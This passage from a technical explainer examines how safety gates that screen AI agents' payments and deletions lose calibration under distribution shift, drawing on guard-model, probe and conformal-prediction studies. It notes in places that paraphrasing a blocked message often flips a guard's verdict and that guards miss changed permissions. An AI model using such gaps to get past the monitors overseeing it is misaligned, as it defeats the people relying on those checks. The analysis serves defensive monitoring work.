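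The limits count unauthorised and fraudulent payments, so they don't cover every mistake an AI agent could make. If an agent with valid permission buys the wrong product, the payment would probably count as neither.

The European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed in November 2025 on a Payment Services Regulation to replace the directive on which these rules are based. The 2018 limits apply until new ones take effect.

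### What buying agents require before paying

Anthropic uses a fixed rule for its browser agent. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits purchases and other financial transactions in every permission mode. It also prohibits permanent deletions, including emptying the trash. The *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* adds trades to the list. Once the user approves the agent's plan, the agent can work independently on other steps, but the user has to complete the purchase. The rule blocks correct payments as well as wrong ones, provided the agent obeys it.

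Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses signed evidence of what the user wanted to support purchases by agents. If the user is present, they sign a record of the exact items and price. If the agent will buy something later on its own, the user signs instructions in advance, which can include a price limit and a deadline. The signature lets a merchant or bank check that a purchase matches what the user approved.

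Such a signature would stop an agent from changing the price after approval. It can't show that the user read the record before signing, and approval fatigue could set in with purchases as it does with commands. Signing instructions in advance takes less of the user's attention but leaves more decisions to the agent. An order for "running shoes under $120", for example, permits many pairs the user wouldn't want.

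## How unfamiliar inputs degrade calibration

A gate's error rates may not hold for cases unlike those used to measure them. For example, auto mode's miss rate was far higher on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests than in Anthropic's own sample. Learned scores have the same weakness because firms calibrate them on past calls, and later calls may differ.

Unfamiliar inputs can make the scores rank calls wrongly, so that a harmful call scores below a harmless one. They can also leave the ranking intact but make the predicted probabilities wrong. Recalibration can correct the probabilities but not the ranking.

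### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Ranking of calls | Probabilities | Usual effect on the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Often wrong | Wrong in either direction | Misses harm or blocks useful work |
| The base rate | Unaffected | Too low if harm becomes more common, too high if it becomes rarer | Misses more harm, or blocks more than it should |
| The meaning of a call | Wrong | Too low if the call has become more dangerous | Misses harm |
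| The agent | Often wrong | Wrong in either direction | Misses new errors and blocks harmless new habits |

New inputs are calls unlike those in the calibration set, such as calls to a tool the agent has just received. The true risk of each call hasn't changed, so a perfect model would be unaffected, but a real one has to extrapolate. If the old payment tool took amounts in cents and the new one takes dollars, a gate trained on the old tool would treat a payment of 50,000 as $500 and underestimate the possible loss a hundredfold. If the units changed the other way, it would hold payments of $500 as if they were $50,000. An unusual file layout, such as the links into a live project in the deletion TechRadar reported, can also make a gate's estimates wrong.

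A call's effect can also change while its text stays the same. Suppose a token reached only the staging environment while the firm was collecting its labels, and someone later gives it access to production. A request to delete a volume still gets the same low risk score, but it can now destroy customers' data. It should rank above calls that it used to rank below, so the order is wrong as well as the probability. If the token loses access instead, the gate keeps stopping calls that have become harmless. A gate that reads the token's current permissions would at least have the information it needs to adjust its scores.

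A gate trained on one agent's errors can miss those of another. Suppose the gate learned from an agent that mistyped amounts, and the firm replaces it with one that copies amounts perfectly but sometimes invents a plausible account number. The gate detects odd amounts but lets the invented accounts through. It may also flag harmless habits of the new agent, such as splitting one request into several calls. If the gate uses a probe, its weights apply only to one model's activations and are meaningless for another model. Rahman and colleagues' thresholds held under new combinations of attack and model, but their score compares a field with the surrounding text and doesn't depend on an agent's typical mistakes.

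### A burst of forged invoices

The base-rate case can be worked exactly if we assume that harmful and harmless calls each look the same as before and only their proportions change. Suppose the share of wrong payments rises from 1% to 10%. The odds that a random payment is wrong rise from 1 in 99 to 1 in 9, which is a factor of

*k* = (0.10/0.90)/(0.01/0.99) = 11.

The odds for every individual payment rise by the same factor, so a payment with a calibrated score of *p* now has a true risk of

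*p*′ = *kp*/(*kp* + 1 − *p*).

For a score of 5%, this is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.95), or about 37%. A score of 0.3% now means 3.2%, and a score of 30% means 83%. The formula always gives a higher risk for a higher score, so the order of the payments doesn't change.

The gate from the invoice example still misses 10% of wrong payments and stops 2% of correct ones. But 1,000 of the 10,000 payments are now wrong, so it lets through 100 of them instead of 10. It stops 900 wrong payments and 180 correct ones, so 83% of its stops are justified, up from 31%. The gate looks better to the people who handle its stops, even though ten times as many errors get past it.

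With a $4 review and a possible loss of $100, the firm should review any payment with a true risk above 4%. After the change, a true risk of 4% corresponds to a score of only 0.38%, so the threshold should drop to that score. A gate that keeps the 4% threshold wrongly runs every payment scored between 0.38% and 4%. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, halving the probabilities more than doubled the rate of harmful trajectories, and here a score of 5% is too low by a factor of seven. Conformal risk control fails in the same way. If a gate used up a 0.2% budget by missing 20% of harmful payments, it would exceed that budget tenfold now that 10% of payments are harmful.

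If harm becomes rarer, the scores overstate the risk instead. When the share of wrong payments falls from 1% to 0.1%, a score of 5% corresponds to an actual risk of only 0.5%, and the gate sends many payments for review when it could have run them.

A real burst of forgeries would probably be worse than in this calculation, because forged invoices differ from ordinary mistakes. Suppose the 900 additional wrong payments are all forgeries and half of them pass the gate. The gate then lets through 450 forgeries and 10 ordinary errors, 460 in all. The risk estimates would then also rank payments incorrectly, so correcting for the new base rate would fix only part of the problem.

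### Why a model can be confident about unfamiliar calls

A classifier learns a boundary between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. Ordinary training does not ensure that its output reflects uncertainty about inputs that are far from all of those examples.

A logistic regression can give its most confident scores to its most abnormal inputs, because its formula has no term for how unusual an input is. Suppose a payment gate uses only the age of the supplier's account, measured in standard deviations from the average, and each standard deviation of extra age lowers the logit by 1. An account of average age has a logit of −5 and a risk score of 0.7%. A new account, two standard deviations younger, scores 4.7%. The firm then imports accounts from a system that stores missing opening dates as the year 1900. A new account with a missing date now appears to be ten standard deviations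 older than average, so its logit is −15 and its score is 0.00003%. The gate would estimate the expected loss on a $50,000 payment to that account at less than 2 cents.

Guard models are more complicated, and normalisation inside the network usually keeps their activations within a limited range, but their training has the same gap. If a guard has learned to associate certain words with harm and an unfamiliar tool log contains none of them, the guard may classify the log as safe with high confidence.

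Researchers knew that unfamiliar inputs degrade calibration before anyone used language models as gates. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) tested classifiers of images, text and advertising clicks. Calibration worsened steadily as distortion of the test images increased. Temperature scaling fitted on undistorted images worked well on other undistorted images but lost much of its advantage under heavy distortion.

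The high-risk end of the scale is especially vulnerable because it has few calibration cases. Suppose that 9,000 of a firm's 10,000 labelled payments score below 1% and nine of these are wrong. The error rate in this group is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.19%. If only 40 payments score above 80% and 32 of them are wrong, the interval is about 65% to 90%. That is too wide to choose between reviewing a payment and blocking it if blocking is cheaper only above 90%. Relative to its size, the low-risk estimate is even less certain, which matters for very large payments. But when harmful calls become more common, more calls receive high scores, and the calibration of those scores is based on a few dozen old cases.

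### Rankings that survive when probabilities don't

In a test on written cases, a probe's ranking carried over to new subject areas much better than its probabilities did. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect whether a described case breaks a rule. They averaged a language model's activations separately over compliant examples and violations, and scored each new text by its position along the line between the two averages. They fitted the probe and its threshold on one of 20 areas, such as health privacy or cryptocurrency regulation, and applied both unchanged to another.

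| | Same area | Different area |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (ranking) | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| ECE after Platt scaling | 2.3 points | 15.6 points |
| False alarm rate of a threshold set for 5% | 5% | Median 7%; 26–31% at the 95th percentile |

The ranking was almost as good in a new area, but the calibration error was nearly seven times as high. The threshold's false alarm rate was close to its target for a typical pair of areas but far off for a few. In the invoice example, a false alarm rate of 5% would stop 495 correct payments a month, while a rate of 26–31% would stop roughly 2,600 to 3,100.

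Larger changes in the inputs worsened the ranking too. Sadhu and colleagues combined 11 collections of text, four on professional and regulatory compliance and seven on harmful content. They tested the probe on each collection after fitting it on the other ten. Mean AUROC was 0.728, with results ranging from 0.549 for legal questions, barely above chance, to 0.917 for medical ones. When they fitted the probe on each collection separately, the mean was 0.849. When they left out a whole family, either all the compliance collections or all the harmful-content ones, AUROC on that family was close to 0.5.

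A classifier that counted words and ignored their order also averaged 0.728 on the omitted collections, so the probe had no overall advantage over it. The probe did much better on regulatory cases (0.783 against 0.523) but worse on some others. Using a larger language model raised the average slightly, to about 0.76.

The probe could also fail when familiar content appeared in an unfamiliar order. It reads the activations at the last token, and when the text ended with the rule instead of the case, AUROC fell to 0.668. Reordering the fields of an agent's tool call could have a similar effect on this kind of probe.

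None of these texts contained tool calls. The tests on omitted collections measured only ranking, and only for the probe, so they don't show how much the calibration of commercial guard models would worsen. Half the examples in the regulatory cases were violations, whereas harm is usually rare among the actions a gate screens.

### Scores that change with the wording

Rewording a text can change a guard model's score even when the meaning stays the same. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model write responses to prompts from a toxicity dataset and then paraphrase each response. They scored all the versions with six guard models and counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the verdict.

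| Guard model | Original confidently unsafe | Original confidently safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 0.49% |

The guard's confident verdicts of "unsafe" (an estimated chance of harm of 75% or more) were much less stable than its confident verdicts of "safe" (25% or less). An agent that rewrote a blocked message could often get it through without intending to evade the gate.

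Part of this difference may be statistical. If nearly all the responses were harmless, some of the high risk scores would have come from an unlucky choice of words, and any paraphrase would lower them. The groups also seem to have been small, since 35.7% matches 5 out of 14 and 53.1% matches 17 out of 32. Finally, the measure counts a response if any one of its paraphrases changes the verdict, so ten paraphrases that each had an independent 5% chance of changing it would give a rate of about 40%.

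Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning. A small language model checked them, but it was not fully reliable. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted at the basic setting were close in meaning, compared with 83% or more at a stricter setting. One published example rewrites "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access", which permits authorised visitors. Llama Guard 3 8B rated the second sentence much safer, and the change in meaning partly justifies that rating.

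A smaller test avoids this objection because people wrote and checked the paraphrases. Llama Guard 3 8B gave a standard refusal an average safety score of 0.999 across various prompts. The paraphrase "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" averaged 0.981, but on at least one prompt it scored 0.96 lower than the standard refusal. A refusal is about as harmless as a response can be, so this was a false alarm caused by wording and context.

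Pinneri and Louizos also measured calibration on a separate set of human-labeled responses. Granite Guardian 2B had the lowest ECE of the six models, at 4.7 points, although paraphrases overturned more than a third of its confident "unsafe" verdicts. When they trained the guards to give paraphrases similar scores, calibration improved for the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models, but Granite Guardian 2B's ECE rose to 8.9 points. Stability and calibration are therefore different goals, though training for one often helps the other.

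The study covers only written responses, but commands can also be paraphrased. `rm -r build` and `find build -delete` both delete the folder `build`. A gate trained mostly on one form might score the other very differently.

### New interfaces and new tools

*UniGuard* measures calibration on agents' tool use and distinguishes a new interface from new content. A new interface presents the guard with a familiar kind of harm in an unfamiliar form, such as a different log format or a policy written by the user. New content has a familiar form but involves a new subject, type of tool or way for harm to occur.

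The guard it starts from, Qwen3Guard 0.6B, was trained on prompts and responses, and its ECE averaged 6.5 points on eight benchmarks of that kind. The table shows ECE on three other benchmarks, with F1 in brackets. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a guard finds most unsafe cases and raises few false alarms. ATBench contains long trajectories of tool use, PolicyGuardBench pairs agents' trajectories with written policies, and DynaBench pairs other interactions with policies that change from case to case.

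| Guard model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 49.2 (9.8) | 41.4 (4.3) | 39.5 (56.7) |
| AgentDoG 4B | 33.6 (71.1) | 46.3 (60.6) | 44.7 (65.9) |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 45.0 (7.1) | 15.2 (87.6) | 8.2 (72.0) |
| UniGuard 0.6B without its calibration step | 26.4 (66.0) | 38.1 (66.8) | 25.4 (74.8) |
| UniGuard 0.6B with temperature scaling instead | 22.4 (65.9) | 20.7 (64.7) | 12.3 (74.8) |
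| UniGuard 0.6B | 7.9 (66.4) | 10.0 (64.8) | 5.9 (74.9) |

Qwen3Guard's result on ATBench is what we would expect if it labeled nearly every trajectory safe, with confidence close to 100%, when about half were unsafe. A gate that relied on it would miss most of the harm. PolicyGuard also failed on ATBench after doing well on the benchmark it was built for. But its ECE was lower on DynaBench than on its own benchmark, so unfamiliar inputs don't always worsen calibration. AgentDoG was designed for trajectories and had the highest F1 on ATBench, but its ECE was still 33.6 points.

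UniGuard's training data presents each of 1,000 safety cases in several forms, including a prompt, a conversation and an agent's trajectory. The calibration step penalises the model when its confidence in one form differs from the probability it gives the correct label in the others, and it penalises overconfidence more heavily. Removing this step hardly changed F1 but raised the average ECE from 7.9 to 30.0 points. Temperature scaling, fitted on data in the familiar forms, reduced it only to 18.5. As in Ovadia and colleagues' tests, a correction learned on familiar data only partly worked on unfamiliar data.

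Poor calibration can also waste reviewers' time. *UniGuard* describes a test in which the guard decides a case alone if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes it on. The threshold was set so that the guard would decide at least 80% of familiar cases. On the three new benchmarks, it decided only 34–42% of cases without the calibration step and 73–78% with it. A model that is overconfident on average can still pass on too many cases if its threshold is close to 100%, which may be what happened here.

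These results don't show how a gate would handle an unseen tool. The paper explicitly makes no claim of robustness to new tools or new areas of harm. ATBench may well include tools that were absent from UniGuard's training, but a single ECE for the whole benchmark can't separate the effect of new tools from that of new log formats. UniGuard was trained on agents' trajectories and Qwen3Guard wasn't, so the benchmark wasn't equally unfamiliar to both. ATBench also tests verdicts on complete trajectories, whereas a gate has to score each call before it runs.

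### A guardrail on another benchmark

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guardrails' decisions on single actions, though it measured accuracy and not calibration. Its benchmark has 324 clicks, keystrokes and similar actions proposed by computer-use agents. Human annotators labelled 80 as allowed, 116 as unrelated to the task but harmless, and 128 as unsafe. One guardrail, DeAction, had a reported accuracy of 84% on MisActBench, the benchmark its developers introduced with it. With the same language model, its accuracy on OSGuard was 58%, and it labelled only 21% of the unsafe actions as unsafe.

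The fall in accuracy from 84% to 58% exaggerates the problem. MisActBench labels steps as aligned or misaligned with the task, so its 84% presumably reflects a choice between two labels, while OSGuard has three. A gate would also block both unrelated and unsafe actions. The published precision and recall imply that DeAction allowed about 52 of the 244 actions it should have blocked, and blocked about 8 of the 80 it should have allowed. Its accuracy in choosing between allowing and blocking was therefore about 81%. Most of its errors on unsafe actions were to label them unrelated. A gate would still block these actions, but a system that asks a person only about unsafe actions could send them to too weak a fallback.

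The benchmark also tests guards when the users' requests stay the same but their surroundings change. For instance, a user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the modified browser also holds entries from other sites. Deleting everything fulfils the request but destroys data the user wanted to keep. The best guard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right about every action from ordinary tasks, but its accuracy was 50% on 58 actions from modified tasks.

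However, all the actions from ordinary tasks should have been allowed, compared with 31 of the 58 from modified tasks. A guard that allowed everything would have scored 100% on the first group and 53% on the second. Gemini was no more accurate than such a guard on the modified tasks, but the result does not show that the modification made it worse. Gemini had also proposed about two thirds of the benchmark's actions, which might have helped its overall score of 79.9%.

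Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then ran an agent on 45 modified tasks. Without a guard, it completed 37.8% of them unsafely. With Gemini as the guard, it completed 33.3% unsafely, or two fewer tasks. The share completed safely was 62.2% in both cases.

### When the rule changes but the case doesn't

Giving a gate the relevant information may not be enough when a permission or policy changes. Sadhu and colleagues tested whether detectors apply the rule they are given or only respond to whether a case sounds like a violation. In one example, a bank may apply simplified checks to inactive personal accounts below $1,000 and inactive institutional accounts below $5,000. Applying those checks to an inactive account with $2,500 breaks the rule if the account is personal but not if it is institutional. Swapping the two limits reverses both answers. The researchers built 200 such sets, each with two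 rules and two cases, so that neither the rule nor the case alone predicts the answer.

A detector that doesn't use the rule gives the same verdict under both versions of the rule, so it can't get all four combinations right. This applies to guard models with a fixed list of harms, such as Llama Guard, because they aren't given the rule. But Latent Policy Guard, which is designed to read a written policy, got all four right in only 1% of the sets, and its AUROC was 0.535.

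In a related test, this guard flagged 182 violations when it had the correct policies. When the violated rule was replaced with one that permitted the same conduct, only 7.1% of the verdicts changed to "safe". Yet the guard correctly cited the relevant rule's position more than 90% of the time. If a gate for tool calls had the same weakness, telling it that a token now gave access to production would hardly change its scores.

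An ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 8B, had an AUROC of 0.507 when it had to answer with a single token. When it could reason in writing first, its AUROC rose to 0.849, and it got all four combinations right in 74.4% of about 40 sampled sets. The test used only one prompt and a small sample, and the written reasoning used far more computation.

The difference could matter for auto mode, because if the single-token first stage fails to detect a changed permission, the call runs without written reasoning. However, auto mode uses much more capable models than Llama 3.1 8B, and they may do better at single-token answers.

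## Detecting a shift and recalibrating the gate

A firm may not learn which payments were wrong until weeks later. To notice in time that its gate is handling unfamiliar calls, it needs signals that don't depend on labels.

### Three warning signals

The first signal of a shift is an input's distance from the calibration data. The imported account with no opening date got a risk score of almost zero, but its apparent age was ten standard deviations above average, which was an obvious warning. *TRACER* (2026), a system that picks tools for an agent, uses a yes-or-no version of this test. If it has no record of the agent's current state, it drops its learned suggestions and searches the full list of tools.

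The second signal is disagreement among models. The firm trains several models on different samples of its labelled data and compares their scores. The scores tend to be close where data are plentiful and diverge elsewhere, but models of the same form can make the same mistake. Suppose three logistic regressions lower the logit by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 for each standard deviation increase in age. They give the imported account logits of −13, −15 and −17. All three probabilities are below 0.001%, so the models seem to agree almost perfectly.

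The third signal is drift in the distribution of scores. During the burst of forged invoices, stops rose from 288 to 1,080 per 10,000 payments, which the firm could see without any labels. But it couldn't tell the cause from the rise alone, because the foreign subsidiary's invoices, which only raised the false alarm rate, would also increase stops, to 684. The cause matters because a burst of forgeries requires a stricter gate, while the subsidiary's invoices require better scores.

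All three signals miss a change in what a call does. If someone gives a staging token access to production, a deletion request made with that token keeps the same text, the same distance from past requests and the same score.

### Sending unfamiliar calls to the fallback

A simple rule sends every call whose unfamiliarity exceeds a limit to the fallback, whatever its risk score. To set the limit, the firm measures the unfamiliarity of *n* calibration cases and takes the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest value. If new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, the chance that a new case exceeds the limit is at most δ. With 100 calibration cases and a δ of 5%, the limit is the 96th smallest value.

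This rule controls only false alarms on familiar cases and doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar cases the detector will catch. A developer can test the detector on known examples of strange calls, but the next strange call may not resemble them. At a 5% false alarm rate, the rule could also flag about 500 of the firm's 10,000 monthly payments, more than the gate stops based on the risk score.

Iqbal and Kumar (2026), in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, used this rule on simulated walking robots with weakened joints, extra weight and reduced grip. Each robot had to choose one of three routes or decline the mission. It first made two fairly safe test movements. A Gaussian process, a model that predicts from similar past cases, then used the results *z* to estimate the robot's chances on harder terrain. The variance of its prediction was

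*s*²(*z*) = *k*(*z*, *z*) − **k**(*z*)ᵀ(*K* + σ²*I*)⁻¹**k**(*z*).

Here *k* measures the similarity of two sets of test results, **k**(*z*) lists the new robot's similarity to each of the 200 robots in the training data, and *K* holds the similarities among those 200. The constant σ² stabilises the calculation, and *I* is the identity matrix. If the new robot resembles none of those 200, **k**(*z*) is close to zero and the variance is close to its maximum. A guard made the robot decline whenever the variance exceeded a limit set using 100 calibration robots.

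The formula doesn't include how well the earlier robots did on hard terrain, so the variance only measures distance. A robot with ordinary test results and a hidden weakness on stairs would pass the guard.

Iqbal and Kumar then tested 80 robots with damage beyond the range in the training data. They had calibrated the planners to choose an infeasible route in at most 5% of missions. A route was infeasible if the robot had failed a trial on any part of it.

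| Planner | Declined, familiar damage | Declined, worse damage | Infeasible route chosen, familiar | Infeasible route chosen, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts success on each terrain | 7.7% | 46.6% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Predicts feasibility of each route | 7.1% | 44.8% | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| Picks a route directly | 31.8% | 60.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

All three planners stayed within the limit, although the guarantee didn't cover the worse damage. But their rates of choosing infeasible routes are calculated over all missions, including declined ones. Among the missions it accepted, the first planner chose an infeasible route in 3.0% of those with familiar damage and 6.6% of those with worse damage. The results also don't separate the guard's effect from the planners' own caution, and the worst-damaged robots probably had fewer feasible routes to choose from. The worse damage was mostly more of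 the same kind, and Iqbal and Kumar say the test doesn't show that the guard reliably detects other shifts.

### Reweighting old cases

If some of the labelled cases resemble the current ones, the firm can give those cases more weight. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each case by how common that kind of input is now divided by how common it was in the calibration data. The paper tests the method on noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, using prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary intervals did so 90.2% of the time on unshifted data and 82.2% after a shift. Reweighting with the exact ratios raised this to 90.8%, but results varied more between trials because the calculation relied on fewer cases.

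The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted cases would be as informative:

*n*_eff = (Σ*wᵢ*)²/Σ*wᵢ*².

If the weight falls equally on 20 of 1,000 cases and the rest get none, the effective sample size is (20*w)²/(20*w²) = 20. With conformal risk control, the smallest budget the firm could set without stopping every action would rise from 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, to 1/21, or about 4.8%.

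The method assumes that the risk of any given call hasn't changed and that the old data contain every kind of call that now occurs. For example, a completely new tool has no old cases to reweight. The firm must also know the ratios or estimate them from unlabelled calls. One way to estimate them is to train a classifier to distinguish old calls from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If it gives a call a probability *q* of being new, the estimated ratio is *q*/(1 − *q*).

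A large effective sample size can hide a gap in the calibration set. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 for one small group and 0.99 for everything else. By the formula above, the effective sample size is more than three quarters of the calibration set, but 1,000 calibration cases would contain, on average, less than one from the group that has become 21 times as common. Bounds that depend on the largest ratio are much more conservative and treat the 1,000 cases as about 48.

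### Correcting for a new base rate

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* applies the same weighting to a change in the base rate. If harm rises from 1% to 10%, each harmful case gets a weight of 10 and each harmless one 0.91. A set of 1,000 cases with ten harmful ones has an effective sample size of about 550. Since the new case may also be harmful, and so have a weight of 10, the smallest possible budget is 10/1,010, or about 1%.

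The firm can estimate the new base rate *b* from the share of payments stopped, *s*, if it knows the gate's miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*:

*b* = (*s* − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*).

In the burst of forgeries, the gate stopped 10.8% of payments, from which the formula correctly estimates a base rate of 10%. The formula fails if the gate's error rates have changed. If half the forgeries pass the gate, it stops 720 payments, and the estimate is 5.9% instead of 10%. With the subsidiary's invoices, the estimate is 5.5%, although the base rate is still 1%.

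### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid having to identify the kind of shift. Applied to a gate, their method replaces the fixed budget α with a working budget that changes after every action:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

The error err_t is 1 if the gate accepted a harmful action and 0 otherwise. The step size γ determines how fast the working budget moves, and Gibbs and Candès use 0.005. When the working budget is below zero, the gate accepts nothing. In Gibbs and Candès's test on stock market volatility, the adaptive method did well on all 12 stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae, for which a fixed version failed during the 2008 crisis.

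Suppose the firm's target and starting budget are both 0.2%. If the gate accepts a wrong payment, the working budget falls to about −0.3%, but only after that payment has gone out. Each later action without an error raises the budget by 0.001 percentage points, so the gate stops roughly the next 299 payments.

Gibbs and Candès prove that after *T* actions, the average error rate differs from α by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(*T*γ), for any sequence of data. For 10,000 payments, this bound is 2 percentage points. The error rate can exceed α by much less than that, because their proof also implies that the number of errors can't exceed α*T* + α₁/γ + 1, or 21 in this case.

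That is a strong limit on the number of errors, even against an attacker, but it doesn't limit their size. If all 21 errors were payments on forged invoices for $50,000 each, the firm would lose $1.05 million, about twice what it lost in the original example with no gate. The firm couldn't get that money back, even if its average error rate fell again after a bad week.

The update also requires the firm to learn of each error before the next payment. If fraud reports take a month to arrive, another 10,000 payments go through at the old setting.

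Later methods control the error rate over shorter periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) keeps the average error rate close to the target over any local stretch of time. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) is designed to keep the risk within its limit throughout. In two shifted streams of mathematics problems with a 5% limit, ordinary conformal risk control failed in all ten runs, with risks of 5.4% and 14.6%. Conformal Selective Acting did not fail in any of 16 test conditions. However, mathematics answers can be checked immediately against an answer key, which is not possible for payments.

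### ToolChain-CRC

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, combine reweighting with calibration on whole trajectories. Their method scores each step from 0 to 1 for problems such as weak search results or a tool error, then combines the scores:

*S* = 1 − (1 − *S*₁)(1 − *S*₂)…(1 − *S*_T).

Three steps scored 2%, 5% and 10% give a trajectory score of 16%. A run of 100 steps, each scored 1%, gets 63%, so long runs can get high risk scores even when no single step does.

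The system accepts a run if its score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise it intervenes by declining, searching again, using a safer tool or asking a person. Conformal risk control sets the threshold. An accepted run counts as a loss if a later audit finds a failure in any step. Since the score can't fall as steps are added, a gate could check it before each irreversible call instead of waiting for the end of the run.

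To handle drift, the method summarises each run as a list of features *z* and weights calibration run *i* in proportion to exp(−*d*(*zᵢ*, *z*)/*h*), where *d* is its distance from the current run and *h* controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With *h* = 1, a run at distance 3 gets about 5% of the weight of an identical one. The method then subtracts a safety margin of √(ln(*m*/δ)/(2*n*_eff)) from the risk target, where *m* is the number of candidate thresholds, δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails, and *n*_eff is the effective sample size.

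Opoku and Banahene set a target of 8% and made retrieval and tools less reliable partway through each test. The table shows the share of runs after the change that the system accepted and that contained a failure.

| Test | Final answer scored alone | Whole run, fixed threshold | ToolChain-CRC | Interventions by ToolChain-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tool chain | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 67.7% |
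| Synthetic search and tool use | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 85.2% |
| Search in public text | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.6% |
| Scripted question answering | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 58.1% |
| Live agent | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% | 86.4% |

In the first four tests, nearly all the improvement came from scoring the whole run. The drift weights made a clear difference only in the live test, where an agent searched public text passages, sometimes used a counting tool, and answered or stopped. The agent didn't use a commercial language model or take irreversible actions.

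In the live test, 5.5% of all tasks were accepted by ToolChain-CRC and failed. It accepted only 13.6% of tasks, so about 40% of the runs it accepted had failed, which makes the 5.5% less reassuring. The high intervention rate is easier to defend because retrieval failed in 91.4% of tasks. At most 8.6% could have succeeded, and the system accepted nearly all of those.

The drift guarantee assumes that risk changes smoothly with the features. The risk of current runs may differ from that of the reweighted calibration runs by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two groups. If a token gains access to production and the features don't include its permissions, this assumption fails because the risk jumps while the distance stays at zero. Opoku and Banahene estimate *L* as the 90th percentile of the slopes observed in past data, so a tenth of those slopes were steeper.

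The resulting bounds can be too wide to use. In one audit on synthetic data, the estimated margin for drift and sampling error was 67.5 percentage points, compared with the 8% target, and the system intervened in 97.7% of runs. Opoku and Banahene treat the margin as a warning rather than a guarantee. In the live test, the effective sample size was about 321, so with 20 candidate thresholds and 90% confidence, the safety margin alone would be 9.1 points, more than the target.

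The method also has an early alarm, which multiplies a running value *M* by

exp{η(*R* − α) − ψ}

after each step. *R* is the observed risk, η sets how strongly the alarm reacts, and ψ keeps *M* from growing on average while risk is acceptable. *M* starts at 1, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 1/δ. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most δ. For example, with a target of 8%, η = 2 and outcomes of either success or failure, each failure multiplies *M* by 4.9 and each success by 0.66. At δ = 5%, the alarm sounds at 20, so two failures in a row trigger it. If the first failure was an irreversible payment, the alarm comes too late. It also needs to know *R* during the run, when only a score may be available.

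### What blocked calls never reveal

Every recalibration method needs labels, but a gate prevents some of the most useful ones from being collected. When it blocks a payment, nobody sees whether the payment would have done harm. In the original invoice example, the gate let 9,712 payments through, and ten of them were wrong. A model retrained on those alone would learn a base rate of 0.1% instead of 1%. If the gate wrongly treats a supplier as dangerous, it blocks every payment to that supplier, which leaves no labels that could reveal the mistake.

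Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that standard corrections for biased samples often can't solve it. One reason is that reweighting needs at least some observed cases of each kind. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that retraining once on only the accepted cases can produce a model as far from the correct one as the set of possible models allows.

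One remedy is to check some blocked cases at random. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) proposes running a fixed share of them, chosen independently of their scores, and weighting each result by one over that share. If the firm checked 10% of its 288 stopped payments, it would find about nine wrong ones and count each ten times, for an estimate of about 90. This method is right on average, but the standard error here is about 28. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) warns that such weights give noisy results when the chance of checking a case is small.

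A lender can test its rules by granting a few loans it would normally refuse. A gate for irreversible actions can't run a random tenth of the deletions it blocks, so it has to get its labels in other ways:

- In a human audit, someone investigates the blocked call without running it, for example by phoning the supplier. This can cover any kind of call, but it takes time. A quick reading isn't enough, since the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.
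- Simulation runs the call on a copy and records the effects. It can label many file deletions cheaply but can't show how a bank or a customer would have responded.
- Parallel scoring lets a new gate score live calls without blocking any. Every call that runs can then get a real label, but the harm is real too. This is suitable for reversible calls, or for irreversible ones that an existing safeguard still checks. In that case, the calls the safeguard blocks remain unlabelled.

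For the invoices, a sensible approach is to score each payment's risk while people still check every payment, then audit a random sample of both blocked and accepted payments after the gate takes over.

Audits can also respond to signs of change. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) tests a method limited to 100 labels. The method starts with eight labels, reserves some for regular checks, and requests up to five per batch for a short period after a surprising result. It corrects for choosing some cases more often than others. It recovered within ten batches 69% of the time after the first change in the data, 80% after the second and 64% after the third.

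### How many new labels are enough

The number depends on whether the firm wants to restore the ranking, reset the threshold or prove a low error rate.

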